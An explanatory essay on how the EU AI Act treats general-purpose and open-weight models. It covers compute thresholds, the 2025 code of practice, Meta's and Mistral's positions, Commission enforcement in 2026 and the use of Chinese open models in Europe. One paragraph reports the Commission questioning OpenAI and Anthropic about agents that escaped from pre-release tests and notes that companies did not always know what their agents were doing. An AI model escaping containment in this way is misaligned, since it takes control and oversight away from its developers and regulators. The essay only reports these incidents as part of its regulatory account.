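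Now suppose a volunteer group trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. That takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is enough to make it a general-purpose model but only a sixtieth of the threshold for systemic risk. If the group publishes the model under Apache 2.0 with the required information, it owes a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. With 2 trillion tokens it would fall below 10^23 FLOP and normally owe neither. Article 28b, Parliament's 2023 proposal, would have imposed its full set of duties in both cases.

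Even the two remaining duties may not apply, because the Act covers only models supplied, even for free, in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and refers to general guidance on EU product law for when a non-profit's upload is commercial. If the duties do apply, the group's coordinator would usually be responsible, though sometimes the group itself might be.

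### The Code of Practice, Meta and Mistral

Independent experts wrote a code of practice to turn the Act's broad duties into specific steps, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for developers of systemic-risk models, safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter.

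Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. Signatories may also get lower fines.

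Mistral had commercial reasons to sign. It sells to European businesses and governments, which can treat a signature as evidence that the company follows the law. Epoch AI also estimated that Mistral Large 2 took twice the threshold compute to train, so the company could expect the heavier duties to apply to its best models.

Mistral's critics say it lobbied as Europe's open-source champion and then behaved like any other AI company. On 8 December 2023, as negotiators were finishing the Act, it posted the weights of a new model, Mixtral, under Apache 2.0. Less than three months later it launched Mistral Large, a closed model that it also sold through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft invested about €15 million in the company. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 but required a separate licence for commercial use. Both that requirement and the model's estimated compute would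 now disqualify it from the EU exemption. In December 2025 Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0.

The fairest part of the criticism is that French ministers may not have known about Mistral's talks with Microsoft when they took the company's side. That matters more than the size of Microsoft's investment, which was small.

The claim that Mistral abandoned openness is weaker, because it kept publishing models, including its largest in 2025. In 2023 it had also lobbied for light rules for all foundation models, not only open ones, so its lobbying was not a defence of open source.

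### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now impose fines, demand documents, test models, and order corrections or a recall. It first used these powers in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, demanded information on security, safety and copyright.

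According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to leading developers and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Developers of open models may well have been among them, because an open licence does not remove the duty to publish a summary. The Commission did not name the companies, but Arab 48 reports that some were Chinese.

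In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. These were closed models on machines the companies controlled, and the developer of an open model would be able to report even less.

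Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. It adds that some experts doubt whether the Act covers accidents during pre-release testing. The Commission has not yet issued a decision against any developer, so nobody knows how strictly it will apply the rules to open models.

### Open releases in Europe

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that thought the exemptions too narrow, predicted that the Act would significantly affect the development and use of open-source AI in the EU. The clearest case of a company withholding an open model came in 2024, before the duties began, when Meta refused to license the Llama 3.2 models that interpret images to people and companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute at the time was over data protection law,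 so this is weak evidence against the AI Act.

The guidelines allow other companies to do the same. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the second company becomes responsible for the model. A small European firm could then inherit duties that a large foreign one had avoided. Talat warned in 2023 about shifting obligations onto small firms, and this could do so more literally.

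Meanwhile, European companies have been adopting Chinese open models. *欧盟的"有条件需要"* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes Siemens building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software. It attributes the trend to lower prices and to American export controls that briefly made one of Anthropic's models unavailable worldwide in June 2026. A company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't risk losing access in this way.

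The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. It has no rule matching Huxiu's claim that any leading Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters has to meet the systemic-risk duties. By Epoch AI's estimates, both Kimi K2.5 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 used less than 10^25 FLOP. The developers of some of the strongest open models available to Europeans may therefore have to provide only the copyright policy and the summary, if their licences qualify. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or effects match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and the developer would have the full set of duties as soon as the Commission informed it.
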